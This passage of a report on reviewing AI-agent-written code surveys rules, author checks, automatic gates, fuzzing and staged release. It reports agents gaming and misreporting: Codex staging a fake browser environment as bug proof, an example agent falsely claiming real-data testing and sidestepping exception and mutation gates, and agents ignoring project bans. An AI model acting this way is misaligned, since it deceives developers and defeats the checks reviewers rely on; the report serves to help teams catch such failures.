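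Most of the rules were not measured. The files contained 14,902 candidate instructions, and many left no trace in the code. For example, if an agent was told to run a static-analysis tool, the finished code looks the same whether or not it did.

Coding agents have trouble following every rule on a long list. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a test of how well agents follow engineering constraints, the best agent met 70.1% of the constraints but met all of them in 19.0% of tasks. For comparison, an agent with an independent 70% chance of following each of five rules would follow all five about 17% of the time.

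*MTAC-IFBench* (2026) found that agents complied almost perfectly with isolated rules, such as which text encoding to use, but much less well where they had to plan and coordinate across the whole job. A written instruction will therefore probably work better for banning broad exception handlers, which is an isolated rule, than for preventing duplicate code, which requires the agent to keep track of the whole codebase. The study also found that, over a long conversation, agents kept following rules in a project's files more reliably than rules in the user's messages.

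The programmer Dan Luu (2026), in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, estimates from daily use that an agent breaks a given clear, strict rule roughly once in 100 days of work. At that rate, ten agents with ten rules each would break one rule a day, which a reviewer can catch, but a thousand such agents would break a hundred a day. The estimate comes from one person's memory, but it explains why a context file can seem reliable to a single developer and still fail a large company.

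### The author's check

Before submitting an agent's change, the person who asked for it can read it and attach the output of a command to each claim of success. To support a claim that the export works, for example, they would include the command that created a file and the file's contents. This practice is meant to catch false reports and broken features, and the surveyed developers rated it highest.

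Its main drawback is the time it takes the author. An author who spends 20 minutes reading each change needs more than three hours to submit ten. That is also part of the benefit, since it discourages people from sending reviewers work they have not looked at themselves.

The output has to come from somewhere the agent does not control. Luu once asked Codex to find the commit that had introduced a bug and prove it with a video. The video showed the feature working before the commit and failing after it. Luu then repeated the test by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to stage the failure. It is safer for the team's own server to run the command and attach the result.

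In Luu's experience, making agents run code helps a lot. When Luu asked agents to explain when a bug had appeared, about half of the explanations were completely wrong. Asking them to test the explanation by running code removed most of the wrong ones, and worked better than having several agents check one another's reasoning. The evidence is one experienced user's account, without a published count.

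Yang, He and Zhou (2026) ran a controlled experiment on whether agents run the checks that a project requires. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, they gave four agents real tasks from open-source projects. Without help, GPT-5.3-Codex ran at least one required check in 4% of its attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in 92%. Quoting the rule in the context file barely changed these rates. But agents that had skipped the checks nearly always ran them after receiving one message naming the rule they had broken, and GPT-5.3-Codex did so in all 27 cases.

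According to the paper's introduction, reminders and quotations were equally successful, but its results show this success only for the message sent afterwards. A team could send such a message automatically whenever a pull request arrives without test output. Checks counted in the experiment even if they failed, so it shows that agents will run tests when told to, but not that their code passes.

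Authors can avoid the work by ticking a box or asking the agent to write the review. One engineering manager whom Newman and colleagues interviewed asks everyone to run the team's AI reviewer before submitting, then runs the same questions again to see whether they did.

### Open-source projects that restrict AI contributions

A company can require its employees to check their work, but an open-source project receives changes from strangers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, called the burden of fabricated, AI-generated security reports "death by a thousand slops". Yang and colleagues collected 455 written rules on AI contributions from 102 open-source communities. The rules they tested ban AI-generated work, require contributors to disclose it, require them to verify it, or reserve critical steps for a person.

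A project can keep these rules in several places. llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, puts its limits on agents' contributions in `AGENTS.md`, which an agent loads automatically. Its disclosure and verification rules are in the contribution guide and the pull request template, which an agent may not read. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* also lists guidelines from the Linux distribution Debian and the security organisation OWASP that require a person to review every change. Both sets of guidelines cite security and human responsibility.

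Agents rarely find these rules by themselves. When the relevant policy was in a file they had to open, they opened it in 12 of 347 attempts. Quoting the rule in the context file made agents more likely to disclose their involvement, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 77% of attempts instead of 37%. Quoting a ban had almost no effect. Three of the four agents never refused to contribute, and GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 attempts. Even after a message that named the ban and asked them to withdraw, the most compliant agent withdrew in fewer than a quarter of cases.

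A ban therefore depends on the honesty of the person using the agent. Maintainers can do little to enforce it, because they can't reliably recognise AI-written code and usually have only a ticked box to go on. The project also loses any good changes that honest contributors would have made with AI. A verification rule depends less on honesty, provided the project runs the checks itself. The study measured whether agents obeyed the rules, but nobody seems to have measured whether projects that adopt the rules end up with less work or fewer faults.

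### Automatic gates

An automatic gate blocks a change until it passes a check, whether or not the agent has read any rules. The experiment on silent data failures supports this approach. When the harness, the program that runs an agent's commands, decided how to handle a failed result, the outcome depended far less on the model.

| Gate | Problem it targets | Main cost | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
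| Rule against broad exception handlers | Needless fallbacks | A few broad handlers are legitimate and need exemptions | Name the exceptions and still return 0 |
| Duplication check | Duplicated code | False alarms about deliberate copies | Write the same logic in different words |
| Mutation testing | Broken features that weak tests miss | Computing time | Write tests that insist on what the code does now, right or wrong |
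| Run that counts fallbacks | Fallbacks and the broken features they hide | Realistic test data and services | Use a default value that needs no handler |

The rule against broad handlers is the cheapest, since static analysis can apply it in seconds. But an agent whose `get_balance` function fails the check could replace the last two lines with these:

```python
    except (DatabaseUnavailable, KeyError):
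        return 0
```

The change passes because the handler now names its exceptions, but the bank still charges customers £5 when the database is down. The rule is useful mainly because it makes somebody look at the line.

A duplication check could make the problem worse. If the check rejects an exact copy, an agent's easiest fix is to rewrite the copy until the check no longer detects it. The codebase then contains a Type-4 clone, which is harder to find than the exact copy. The error message should therefore include the existing function's name and an instruction to call it.

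Mutation testing is slow because the tests run again for every planted fault. If the tests take two minutes, a run with 500 faults takes almost 17 hours on one machine. Planting faults only in the changed lines might reduce the number to 20, and the run would then take 40 minutes.

In the last gate, the team runs the whole program on realistic data while a tool counts how often each exception handler runs. If all the services are working, the counts should be close to zero. In the wiki example, the tester would have seen the fallback running and looked for the bug. A second run with the database switched off shows whether the planned fallbacks work. The method misses code such as `row.get("balance", 0)`, which returns 0 for a missing balance without raising an exception.

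There seem to be no published trials of whether any of these gates reduces failures in agent-written code. The closest evidence is a case study, *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which analyses eight weeks of silent failures in one live system that runs AI agents. Thousands of tests and hundreds of other checks had prevented none of the new kinds of failure, but they stopped 87% from happening again. The data include only failures that occurred, so they would not show any new kinds that the checks had prevented. The 87% figure suggests that gates work best against faults that a team has already seen.

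The paper also recommends testing each guard by deliberately introducing a fault. For example, a team could submit the original `get_balance` function and see whether anything blocks it.

### Testing with random inputs

Luu prefers a more ambitious gate, fuzzing, and would use it in place of most human review. Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and checking that certain facts always hold. For the invoice export, a fuzzer might check that the file contains one row for each invoice and that every total matches. If it created invoices through the app's own form, it would find the empty file at once. Adding random punctuation to clients' names would soon expose the misplaced comma too.

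Luu's confidence comes from ten years at Centaur, which designed processors and did not review code by default. About 1,000 machines generated and ran tests for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers, and the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu estimates that testing took 55% of the staff's effort.

This impressive result comes from one company with specialist testers, and a processor has a much more exact specification than a shop's checkout. Luu has since used the method on many kinds of software and says it worked on all of them. Other programmers who tried it on Luu's advice found real bugs quickly. These reports come from people who chose to try the method, and there was no comparison group.

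Agents make fuzzing much less work, but Luu finds that they design fuzzers badly. A fuzzer written by an agent often finds serious bugs within minutes but misses basic cases that a person would include. Somebody still has to decide what should always be true of the program, and if an agent chooses properties that are too easy to satisfy, the fuzzer will find nothing. Fuzzing also doesn't reduce duplicated code or help anyone understand how the system works.

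### Limits and priorities at review

Many developers don't want to spend more time on review. In earlier research that Houck cites, developers wanted to spend about 7% of their working time on it, or less than three hours of a 40-hour week. The typical respondent to Newman's survey spent six to ten hours. Most other practices at this stage try to make better use of the hours available.

**Size limits.** In that survey, 47% of developers found a change too large at least half the time, and 60% said this had become more common since AI-assisted coding arrived. The evidence for a limit comes from older observational studies, in which reviewers found fewer defects per line in long reviews. A limit could help reviewers find any of the four problems, but authors have to put effort into splitting their work, and they can meet the limit with a series of small changes that make sense only together.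 Houck points out that researchers had recommended small, well-explained changes for years, yet in a 2016 Microsoft study only 26% of developers said they always described a change in detail.

**Risk tiers.** Osmani suggests deciding how closely to read a change by asking what happens if it breaks, how long the code will last, and how many people need to understand it. This is opinion, but Meta has put a similar idea into practice. Houck reports that Meta's system for approving low-risk changes has reviewed more than 535,000 and that over 331,000 of those were merged. They were reverted about a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

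Those figures don't show that automatic approval is as safe as human review. The system picks changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so they should have fewer incidents whoever approves them. A fair test would send a random half of the eligible changes to people and compare the two halves. Tiers free reviewers to look for the four problems in other changes, but don't catch any of them directly, and Meta's engineers accept that people may learn less about the code as a result. A small duplicate is likely to be approved automatically, because a two-line tax function looks harmless. Authors can also keep a risky change in the low tier by describing it as routine maintenance.

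**Reviewers who know the code** are the most likely to notice a duplicate tax function or a wrong business rule. The evidence for this practice is observational, mainly the Microsoft finding that unfamiliar files take longer to review. Developers in the newer survey also rated narrowing their reviews to one part of the codebase about as highly as spending more time on review. The drawback is that changes queue behind a few experts, and the queue gets worse if nobody else learns the code. A team can appear to follow the practice by naming an owner who approves everything.

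A team can **cap the number of unreviewed pull requests** each person may have open at once, including those from their agents. The argument for a cap rests on the queue model, in which waiting time grows with the number of changes in line. Under a cap, finished code waits with its author, who can improve it or review other people's changes in the meantime. A cap doesn't detect faults, and it may delay urgent work. There seems to be no trial of one for agent-written code. Authors can evade a cap by putting more into each pull request, while a size limit alone encourages them to open more pull requests, so the two work better together. A target such as merging three pull requests a week, which one interviewee described, works against a cap by encouraging people to open more.

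### After the merge

In a staged release, a team gives a new version to a small share of users first and extends it to more only if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from a broken feature only if somebody notices the harm. Luu compared major incidents at work with the resulting support requests and found that an incident typically affected about 200 people for each request.

Suppose a company releases a new version to 1,000 of its app's 100,000 users. If the export fails for all 1,000, the company can expect about five complaints. If it fails for only 20 of them, the company will probably receive none and release the faulty version to everybody. Luu suspects that people complain even less about minor faults, so these estimates may be too high.

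Monitoring therefore has to measure the result that customers care about, such as the share of exported files that are empty. Somebody has to think of each measure and keep it working. Monitoring doesn't limit the damage if teams extend every release to more users on a timer, whatever the measures show. Luu, drawing on experience, recommends staged release and monitoring to find gaps in testing. Luu has also built a system in which agents turn support requests into proposed fixes with new tests. People review all of these fixes, so the system also adds to the review queue.

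Scheduled deletion targets fallbacks and duplicates that nobody returns to. A team gives each fallback or temporary copy an expiry date, and an automatic check fails after that date unless somebody deletes the code or renews the date. Support for the practice is mostly opinion, although *When Errors Become Narratives* recommends actively removing complexity. Liu and colleagues' data also give a reason to try it, since people seemed to remove issues early or leave them alone. Someone could delete code that is still needed but runs only once a year. An agent could also renew every date automatically, so a person should have to approve each renewal.

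### One pull request through the gates

Suppose an online shop sells monthly subscriptions, and its owner asks an agent to give 10% off renewals to customers "who have been with us for a year". The agent writes this:

```python
def renew(user):
    discount = 0
    if months_since(user.joined) >= 12:
        try:
            discount = offers.loyalty_discount(user.id)
        except Exception:
            discount = 0
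    charge(user, user.fee * 1.2 * (1 - discount))
```

The list of offers uses customer numbers, but `user.id` is a login number, so the lookup fails for everybody and the handler turns each failure into a discount of zero. The last line repeats the tax rule from `add_tax`. The agent's only test replaces the lookup with a mock that always returns 10%, so a £50 subscription costs £54 with tax and the test passes. But the agent reports that it tested the feature against the real list of offers.

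The project's context file included instructions to reuse `add_tax` and to let exceptions stop the program, but the agent followed neither.

The author then looks for output that supports each claim. The test log shows one test with a mock and none against the real list, so the author removes the false claim. The author is in a hurry and submits the change anyway.

The rule against broad handlers rejects `except Exception`. The agent replaces it with `except OfferNotFound`, which passes the rule and hides the same failure. The duplication check misses `user.fee * 1.2` because it is short and looks different from the code in `add_tax`.

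During mutation testing, the tool replaces `user.id` with 0 and the test still passes, which suggests the test is too weak. The agent strengthens it by making the mock accept only `user.id`. The test now passes the mutation testing gate, but it requires `user.id`, which is the wrong number.

The next gate runs renewals for 40 loyal customers in a copy of the shop where the list of offers works, and the exception handler runs 40 times. A programmer investigates and finds the login number. After the programmer corrects it in both the code and the test and removes the handler, the discount works.

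The change is only eight lines long, so a tier based on size alone might have allowed automatic approval. But this team has someone who knows the payments code review every change to it. The reviewer recognises 1.2 as the tax rate and asks for a call to `add_tax`.

The remaining fault is that customers will get the discount three months early, which costs the shop £15 per customer before tax. The owner meant customers who had paid for a year, but `user.joined` is the date they began a three-month free trial. The code does what the request seemed to ask for, so the author and the reviewer accepted it and every test passes. The staged release shows nothing unusual because the charges go through and customers rarely complain about paying too little. The owner could have prevented this by including a few example customers and their expected prices in the request, but only if one of them had started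 with a free trial.
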